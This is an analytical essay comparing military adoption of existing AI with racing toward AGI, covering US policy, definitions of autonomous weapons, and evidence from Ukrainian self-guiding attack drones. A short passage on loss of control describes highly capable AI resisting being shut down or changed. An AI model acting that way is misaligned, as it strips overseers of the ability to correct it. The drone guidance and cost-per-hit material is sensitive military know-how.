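# Military Adoption of Existing AI as an Alternative to Racing Toward AGI

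## Two ways for states to compete in AI

Military adoption of existing AI is a strategy for competing with a rival power. The state puts AI that already works into wide use across its armed forces, in drones, software that helps officers find targets, supply and repair, and headquarters paperwork. Advocates offer this as an alternative to racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The debate mostly concerns the United States and China. People on both sides usually take the rivalry between the two countries as given and disagree about how to compete.

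### Racing to AGI

AGI has no settled definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) set a higher bar, requiring that level in every cognitive domain and the ability to pursue complex goals autonomously over long periods. The choice of definition largely determines whether AGI is still to come or already exists, as a few researchers maintain. The 2026 paper also distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which works only within a specific domain, such as recognizing vehicles in photographs, and from artificial superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI.

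Frontier racing means speeding up the most advanced AI development mainly to reach AGI before a rival. A government that spends heavily on AI because it expects economic growth is not racing in this sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare this case with national income, which every country wants more of without being in a GDP race, because there is no finish line. In a race to AGI, the finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. A government that believes AGI would bring this advantage has reason to avoid any rule that would slow its own developers, and to slow its rival's developers where it can.

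The clearest official statement of this strategy is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on how economic relations with China affect national security. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items that AI developers need a "DX rating", the top priority for government orders, so that suppliers fill those orders before others. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

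Their definition of AGI is inconsistent, though. It starts with systems as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, but by the end of the same sentence the systems surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher and comes close to what others call superintelligence. Managers of a program to build AGI would not know which standard to meet.

Other official statements are vaguer. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title but appears not to mention AGI explicitly. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence of a race narrative, would suit a strategy of adoption just as well.

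### Putting existing AI to use

Under an adoption strategy, a state competes by using available AI widely and effectively. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) propose a version for the whole American government, with the armed forces as a large part of it. Their recommendations include training public employees of all kinds to use AI, bringing together data that agencies keep in separate systems, buying computing power, and spending billions of dollars on procurement over a few years, especially for the Pentagon. In their view, a country can produce the world's best models and still fall behind one that uses AI better.

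In armed forces, the strategy covers quite different things, including autonomy, meaning machines that move or fight with less human direction. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite and improve the American military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command is still mostly a plan. Two months after the announcement, its organizers circulated a memo with deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). They aim to have it operating by October 1, 2027.

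A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American example is Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines images and other intelligence on one screen and points out possible targets.

Logistics gets less attention. In predictive maintenance, a typical use, software compares sensor readings and repair records from many vehicles or aircraft to estimate which part is likely to fail soon, so a crew can replace it before it breaks. Horowitz and Kahn list this with supply chains and acquisition paperwork among the "mundane areas" where AI could help. Staff work belongs in the same group, and none of these uses requires AGI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), officials hope AI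 can clear up the "dysfunction" caused by outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents.

The two strategies partly overlap. Horowitz and Kahn do not want American officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they concede that some of the best policies for adoption (support for research, more electric power) would also bring more advanced systems sooner. They object to pursuing AGI at the expense of near-term use. A government therefore has to decide which goal gets the money and skilled people when there is not enough for both, and how much caution to give up for speed.

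### Who picks the target

Much of the argument about military AI depends on how much a weapon does by itself, and people use the word "autonomous" loosely. A drone attacking a tank illustrates the different degrees of autonomy.

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches video from its camera and steers it into a target, such as a tank. If jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot can no longer steer. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the tank on the screen, and onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch even if the link drops. A person still chooses the particular tank to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its operator sends it to an area, where the software identifies which objects are tanks and attacks one.

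All three exist. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself in the attack, had a human pilot for most of the flight and terminal guidance for the final dive, as Noah Tan explained in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Tan's example of an autonomous weapon is the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets with no operator involved. He also cites the Israeli Harpy, which could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, long before modern AI. A radar's transmissions reveal its position, so a fairly simple machine can find it. Telling a tank from a tractor by its appearance is much harder, and modern image recognition helps with that task.

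The Harpy counts as autonomous under the official American definition because that definition depends on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the software is. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. This class includes terminal guidance and "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further steering. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so a weapon sent out to find any tank of a given model would count as autonomous.

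In practice the border can be hard to find. Tan, in Just Security, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, the directive does not settle whether a person has still selected the targets. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Countries have not agreed on a definition in international talks either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

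### In the loop and on the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can engage without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

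Some warships have air-defense systems that can operate with a human on the loop. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, described them in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Missiles may come at a ship from several directions, too fast for the crew to respond to each one, so the crew can switch the system to an automatic mode, in which it detects and shoots down the missiles. Countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s but have seldom used the automatic modes in war.

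The same weapon can be used with more or less human control. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission without help. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts that person in the loop. As Tan observes in Just Security, a weapon is autonomous partly because someone decides to let it act alone. An outsider could not be sure from examining the drone how its owner meant to use it, and the owner could change that use during a war.

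The United States does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does and senior American officers, Scharre says, often talk as if it did. The official standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

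### Misplaced trust, accidents and loss of control

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if that person judges well, and people can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer approves a target because the software has marked it, without looking hard at the evidence. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Training meant to correct one of these errors could easily make the other worse.

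*Fratricide* is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Scharre cites the Patriot, an American air-defense system involved in several such incidents in 2003.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. In a military setting, the phrase can be mistaken for losing control of a drone or a battle. If a Patriot battery fires at the wrong aircraft, its crew can shut it down. The worry about AGI is that highly capable systems whose goals conflict with their makers' would resist being shut down or changed. Rendall and colleagues count this as one of three dangers of an AI race. The other two are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival overtakes the country that started the race, or the race sets off a war.

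### What "existing AI" means in December 2026

The leading AI models now work as agents, carrying out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. In September 2025, between these two measurements, Horowitz and Kahn described the most advanced language models as shallow in their reasoning and lacking long-term memory. Existing AI therefore becomes more capable each year, and an army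 that adopts it now gets systems that would have seemed far off when the Commission made its proposal. Armed forces do not get all of these capabilities at once, because the small computer on a cheap drone cannot run models of that size, and a headquarters may take years to buy and approve software that a company can start using in an afternoon. But a strategy of adoption is no longer limited to narrow AI, and as the available models improve, adopting existing AI becomes harder to distinguish from using AGI.

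Both strategies are dangerous. Fielding AI widely puts fallible software into weapons and command posts, where its mistakes can kill people and could widen a war. Racing to AGI might bring a decisive advantage, or it might produce a system that nobody, including the winner, can control. Which strategy gives a state security at lower risk?

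## The argument for adoption over racing, and the argument against it

Horowitz and Kahn's September 2025 argument in *Foreign Affairs* has four premises: a race to AGI has no agreed finish line, AI improves step by step, countries gain power from a technology by adopting it widely, and rivals catch up. If all four hold, a government gains more from expanding its use of AI that already works than from racing to AGI.

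### Horowitz and Kahn's premises

Researchers disagree about what AGI is, so Horowitz and Kahn call any policy built around reaching it dubious. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, makes the same complaint in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), which collects definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. This vagueness is a weaker objection to racing than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage could be the target of a race, whatever people call it. A government could gain the ability to disarm its rivals without ever noticing that it had built AGI.

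Horowitz and Kahn based the premise of steady progress on their judgment of the models of 2025. They thought superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent. They saw GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before, as a normal advance, and thought the best language models still had many of the weaknesses that models had in 2022. They expected AI to keep improving in steps, as earlier general-purpose technologies (those that many industries can use) had.

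Proponents of adoption use history to support their premise about diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide use. Alessandro Volta's battery dates from 1799 and Nikola Tesla's work on alternating current from nearly nine decades later, yet power outlets became common in homes only long after that. The German Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that owed its position to better production rather than better engines. Proponents also cite electricity as evidence that rivals catch up, since nobody captured the world market for it or stopped others from improving on it. Their current evidence is that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Huawei increasingly keep pace with American ones.

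These examples support the claim that inventors seldom keep the gains to themselves. They are less useful for settling the question that divides the two camps, because advocates of racing expect AGI to do research on building better AGI, and dynamos and engines could not do research to improve their own designs.

Horowitz and Kahn also cite some estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and industry surveys in which 88 percent of pilot projects never reached production. They conclude that government should show companies how to fit AI into a large bureaucracy. A skeptic could conclude from the same figures that much of the money for adoption would be wasted.

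### Other versions of the argument

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a similar position in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). Ding thinks American security officials are preparing for a sprint when the contest is a "diffusion marathon", in which each country spreads AI through its economy over decades. In an interview with the South China Morning Post (2026), he also used electricity as an example. The Soviet Union was a leader in electrical innovation, but by 1970 the United States had spread the technology more widely. Even in the United States, productivity gains came about four decades after the first dynamo, because they depended on other inventions such as steam turbines. Ding would therefore judge a country by how well it moves breakthroughs from its top laboratories to small firms in places like Iowa or Qinghai. His theory is about how nations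 grow strong over generations, and that growth does eventually pay for armies, but it would be little help to a war planner worried about Taiwan in the next few years.

Paul Scharre makes a more military version of the argument. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the United States and China are in an "adoption competition". American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that lead is worth nothing on the battlefield if the American military is five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, which Scharre considers a charitable estimate.

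Scharre's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) adds evidence from earlier wars. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but Japan and the United States had overtaken it by the Second World War, partly because Britain had put its air force in charge of naval aviation. Scharre also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the average gap in military technology between the two sides was under three years. On this view, most wars are between opponents with roughly equal equipment, and the side with better methods has the edge. But an army too slow to benefit from a laboratory's lead will also be slow to adopt existing AI, so Scharre's arithmetic is also a reason to doubt that adoption will bring quick results.

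Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND do not choose between adoption and racing. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which summarizes their July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, they argue that the United States is in at least five races with China at once. It is racing to build the best AI, to bring AI into its national security agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the chips, data centers and standards that other countries use. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid. Kahl and Mitre want the government to make sure AI laboratories have computing power, data, skilled people and energy. They object only that being first to AGI would not be enough. Their position is sensible, but it leaves open which race a government should neglect if it cannot pursue them all.

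### Tegmark's opposite reason

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, also wants the United States to strengthen its defense with AI it already knows how to control, but for nearly the opposite reason to Horowitz and Kahn's. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone can control it. When the U.S.-China Commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI, Tegmark (2024) called the idea a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark expects both countries to lose this one as soon as either builds AGI.

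*The Hopium Wars* proposes building "tool AI" instead of AGI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Companies could build as much tool AI as they liked, provided it met national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. They could build AGI only once they could give a numerical guarantee of its safety. For comparison, the paper puts the failure rate that regulators allow for a jet engine at below 0.0001 percent per hour.

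Tegmark defines tool AI only by whether people can control it, so an AI agent that worked unattended for a week would count as a tool if people could reliably stop and correct it. This could mislead readers, since most people would think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing until somebody picks it up. Under Tegmark's definition, "build tool AI" means nearly the same as "build safe AI", which almost no one disputes. A controllable system could also help its users write the code for an uncontrollable one. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. That is no doubt true, but it doesn't show that they have control.

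Tegmark's argument is independent of Horowitz and Kahn's. They think a race to AGI wastes effort because AGI is probably not close, and he thinks it is suicidal because AGI probably is close. They cannot both be right about the timing, but either argument would be enough to reject racing. Scharre's argument does not depend on the timing. He told 80,000 Hours that it is "kind of bonkers" to deny that AGI could transform society within a few decades, and he still thinks adoption decides who gains militarily. News that AGI is near would therefore undermine Horowitz and Kahn's argument, make Tegmark's more urgent and barely change Scharre's. A reliable method of controlling AGI would remove Tegmark's objection but would not affect the other two arguments.

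### Why a government might race anyway

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular among American officials after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give a fuller account of the reasoning, which rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends heavily on who gains that advantage, and some other country is already racing or is likely to start.

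The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If AGI can do most or all human labor, including research, then a country running very many copies of it could speed up its whole economy and its weapons development, and turn the resulting wealth and technology into military superiority. Some expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research, the improved AI does still better research, and progress keeps accelerating. An initial lead of a few months could then grow into a very large one.

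Electricity took decades to spread because people had to invent the appliances, rewire the factories and train the workers. The best answer to this argument from diffusion is that an AGI could do much of that work itself. It might even rewrite an army's old software and draft its new doctrine, in which case the country that had neglected adoption in order to race would catch up in adoption too.

Strategists sometimes speak of a "wonder weapon", a single capability that would settle a conflict at once. Candidates include a cyberattack thorough enough to shut down a rival's command networks before the rival can retaliate, a way to find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike, and a defense that no missile could get through. Even if a government sees only a modest chance that a rival will acquire one, it stands to lose enormously by being second.

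Two further arguments for speed concern safety. Researchers may need very capable AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to control them. If so, slowing down AI would also slow down safety research. The second argument comes from the political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the dangerous time is the long uncertain period before AGI, when each country must guess what the other has, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a country seeking a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to keep its progress secret.

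Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Each cell below gives country A's payoff, then country B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
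| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in both cases, and so does B, so each gets 2 when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

The table assumes that a country racing alone wins something worth having, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. A country may need a large lead in AI capability to dominate its rivals, though people tend to imagine that at some level a single step is enough. A country at level 30, for example, might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the leader would have to pull far ahead and stay there.

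An advantage in AI is hard to keep while others can copy the leading models. Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and Scharre gives this as a reason their models trail by only a few months. Spies can also steal a model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that could neither copy nor steal a model might sabotage or bomb the data centers. An intelligence explosion might happen too fast for rivals to do any of this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also raise the chance that nobody controls the result, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

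Economists similarly disagree about whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance. A RAND report contrasts the view that rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes with the view that AGI differs from earlier technologies and could let the leader stay ahead for good. Military planners also worry that even a one-year lead can matter if the leader uses that year to attack.

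James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI would not enable a country to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A disarming first strike would have to work on the first attempt, against all the rival's nuclear forces at once, without a realistic test beforehand. Meanwhile, the defender could build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a country with an AGI-driven economy and far better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon's argument is persuasive for weapons people can now describe, but less so for the ones they cannot yet describe, which are largely what believers in wonder weapons have in mind. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that a leader who wrongly believes a rival is close to such a weapon may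 attack to prevent it.

Short of nuclear war, there are practical limits to what better technology can achieve. Scharre complained to 80,000 Hours that in many accounts AGI arrives and then "magic happens", with robot factories appearing from nowhere, when somebody has to mine the metal and build the factories. The 2026 war with Iran showed how much quantity can matter even to the side with the better software. By Scharre's figures, a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million and the Iranian Shahed drones it shoots down cost $35,000 or less, and by June the United States had used roughly half of its Patriots. There are also political limits. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan without winning, although its technology was far better than its enemies'. Neither country threatened its survival, and it was not willing to do whatever it took to win.

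After considering the dangers of a race and these doubts about the prize, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff for each country when both race from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but on their numbers racing still never does worse than restraint. If the rival holds back, both choices get 3, and if the rival races, racing gets 1 instead of 0. A government unsure about its rival would therefore race anyway. Their conclusion depends on considerations outside the table. They argue that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. In a footnote that probably deserves more weight than the table, they also raise the possibility that human extinction would be worse than domination by a rival, which could make a mutual race the worst outcome of all.

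Racing also carries the risk that AGI never arrives. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025), published in War on the Rocks, sorts the debate into three camps. Joseph Webster, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, describes the sprinters as putting AGI ahead of every other long-term investment in national security. That could mean cutting back or scrapping the next American fighter or attack submarine. If AGI then failed to arrive, the country would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China consolidated its lead in industry. Webster prefers the marathon "for now" because a government on that course can speed up or slow down as evidence comes in. However, the option to speed up is worth much less if the decisive stretch of the race lasts months and a government takes a year to notice it.

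### The premises a year later

Webster's preference depended on AGI being unlikely in the near term, and Horowitz and Kahn relied on much the same forecast. Events in 2026 have gone against that forecast. In the METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research. The length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These gains, along with AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics, make "shallow reasoning" a poor description of current models. GPT-5 may have been a normal advance, but such advances have come quickly and together amount to a large improvement.

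Progress has been less even on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a commander's work, such as judging whether an enemy is bluffing, is closer to these tasks than to programming because it has no answer key.

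The evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research is more worrying for opponents of racing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one of the leading developers from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI itself, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have limited means of checking the estimate.

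Even so, faster progress toward AGI does not establish that the first country to reach it would dominate. In response to the assessment, Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

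Of the four premises, steady and modest progress has held up least well. The lack of a finish line is as true as before, but it still does little to settle the argument. Rivals do catch up with models on public sale. That may become less true, because distillation requires access to the model, and Scharre notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed releasing some systems for fear that criminals would use them for cyberattacks. If companies keep their best models internal for longer, the gap that matters to a government could become wider than the one outsiders can measure.

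The premise about diffusion has held up best. Webster had counted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan among the skeptics who thought AGI was decades away, if it came at all. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI a transformative technology and take seriously the prospect of AI that improves itself. They still expect the pace of society's transformation to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. One can therefore accept the premise without having a low opinion of what AI can do. An earlier essay on the same website, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not be something anyone could act on, because the gains would still depend on other innovations and on diffusion.

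This is still a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues present it as one of four theses that define their outlook, and they are founding a laboratory partly to gather evidence about it. It may also describe armies less accurately in war than in peace. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made protection against roadside bombs a priority, and by Scharre's account the Pentagon fielded 10,000 armored vehicles in about a year and a half after years of delay. Organizations that resist change can move fast when people are dying, and they might move faster with an AGI's help.

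### Armies that use frontier models

The choice between adoption and racing was clearer when military AI meant a program that recognized tanks. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz left open whether armed forces could use commercial AI directly. If they could, military uses would spread quickly and the first country to develop them would gain little; otherwise, the leading powers might keep a larger advantage. The first possibility looks closer to what happened. Large language models are now part of Maven, and Scharre thinks the American campaign against Iran was probably their first significant use in battle. The Pentagon has also put them on its classified and unclassified networks.

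These models come from companies that are trying to build AGI, and large Pentagon purchases give those companies another reason to build better ones. Tegmark's line between tools and AGI becomes hard to draw when a military headquarters plans air strikes with the current frontier model and expects its subscription to include next year's. Tegmark would halt AGI until someone can show it is safe, but the other advocates of adoption do not propose to stop the research.

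Scharre goes further and wants the United States to keep its lead in models. He thinks tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation might stretch a three-month lead to as much as 18 months, which would give the armed forces time to learn to use the AI they have. Chips also matter to his argument because running AI across a whole military takes a great deal of computing power, even if nobody is training a new model. A Chinese official would have trouble telling from those export controls whether the United States meant to win a race to AGI or a competition in adoption.

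Adopting AI quickly also does not guarantee adopting it well. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) defines success in the marathon as accumulated net benefit, the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, an army that fields AI everywhere and then has to withdraw half of it after a series of accidents could end up with less net benefit than one that started later.

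## Drones that guide themselves to the target: the evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what existing AI adds in combat, because both armies have put it on large numbers of weapons and used them against an enemy that adapts. The best-documented use is terminal guidance on first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small quadcopters, usually loaded with explosives, whose pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

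### One strike, step by step

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), interviewed makers and users of several guidance systems for its March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. One of the most widely used systems was the VGI-9. Before a mission, the drone's pilot enters a PIN code so that Russian soldiers who capture the drone cannot use the targeting function. The pilot then flies toward the front by hand, watching live video and a reading of radio interference. If jamming becomes too strong, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area.

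If a truck then comes into view, the pilot checks an enlarged part of the picture, decides whether the truck is a target and, if so, locks on. In a similar product from the company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck, and the software takes the controls. One algorithm tracks the truck through the video, another flies the drone, and a small neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline as the truck moves. With the VGI-9, the pilot can still adjust the aim while the radio link lasts, for example toward thinner armor.

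The link fails near the truck because Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters. The drone then flies on using only its own camera. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar said the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters. The longer distances matter because a pilot who cannot lock on until the drone is 100 meters from the target must first fly it through the jammed zone.

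Self-guidance helps even when nobody is jamming the drone's radio signal. Hills and buildings can block the signal, and it can lag by two or three seconds. A truck moving at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 meters in that time, so a pilot who steers by the delayed picture is aiming behind the truck.

### Why small models are enough

Following an object that a person has already pointed out is a simple task, and the simplest systems can do it without identifying the object. Automatic target recognition, where software finds possible targets and marks them for the pilot, is harder but still involves only a short list of categories. A Ukrainian system called ZIR recognizes infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defense systems, armored vehicles and tanks. A model with such a narrow task can run on a cheap chip inside the drone. The Fourth Law's module, a camera and a small computer board, costs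 about $50 to $100.

Developers also save money by retraining free, open-source vision models. Bondar told Breaking Defense that they often tailor the training data to one sector of the front and one type of drone. A reconnaissance drone at high altitude films a tank from a different angle and distance than an FPV drone does, and the type of camera matters too.

Ukraine's defense ministry built a shared collection of battlefield images for training AI models, which volunteers and companies label according to common rules. A separate set for testing includes, for a given tank, pictures of it in other colors, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net, according to CSIS. Approved companies train their models on the ministry's computers and take away only the finished software, encrypted. Retraining can be quick. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound,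 needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then updates every station remotely.

The images have become valuable to other countries too. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, said that foreign partners could train their models on "real data from a modern war", as quoted in The Insider's *General AI* (2026). In return, Ukraine would get new systems faster.

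### What the CSIS study found

Bondar's main result is that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Pilots can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. They can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to fly an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice.

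These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Nobody ran a controlled trial in which guided and unguided drones attacked similar targets under similar conditions. CSIS reports that several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed on the hit rates, which is some evidence for them. But people in the same trade tend to hear the same numbers, and some of them sell the product. Units may also have saved their few guided drones for clear days and easy targets. A hit rate that counts only drones that got close enough to lock on will be much higher than one that counts every launch.

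The baseline success rate is also uncertain. Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on only 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots succeed on 30 to 50 percent. A guided drone that succeeds 75 percent of the time is only about twice as good as a highly skilled pilot. Guidance therefore helps most when pilots are new or average, as they usually are in an army that keeps losing people and training replacements.

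Few drones could guide themselves to the target when Bondar wrote. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million built that year. She cautioned in Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

### Cost per hit

If every launch independently has the same probability *p* of hitting, the expected number of drones per hit is 1/*p*, which is 6.7 at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

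An ordinary FPV drone costs $200 to $1,000, according to Bondar's presentation in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). The table assumes a price of $500 and adds $100 for the guidance module.

| | Hit rate | Cost per launch | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, typical pilot | 15% | $500 | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| Flown by hand, skilled pilot | 40% | $500 | 2.5 | $1,250 |
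| Guided, at the CSIS rate | 75% | $600 | 1.3 | $800 |
| Guided, if the true rate is much lower | 30% | $600 | 3.3 | $2,000 |

For a typical pilot, guidance cuts the cost of a hit by about three quarters. Guidance can save money even if the CSIS figures are inaccurate, because the module adds only a fifth to the price of the drone. It lowers the cost of a hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 15 percent to above 18 percent. If the true rate for guided drones were only 30 percent, a hit would still cost 40 percent less than without guidance.

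The arithmetic overstates the drones' effectiveness because it treats launches as independent, when a net or decoy that defeats the first drone will probably defeat the second. It also counts hits rather than destroyed targets, and a tank may take several hits to destroy.

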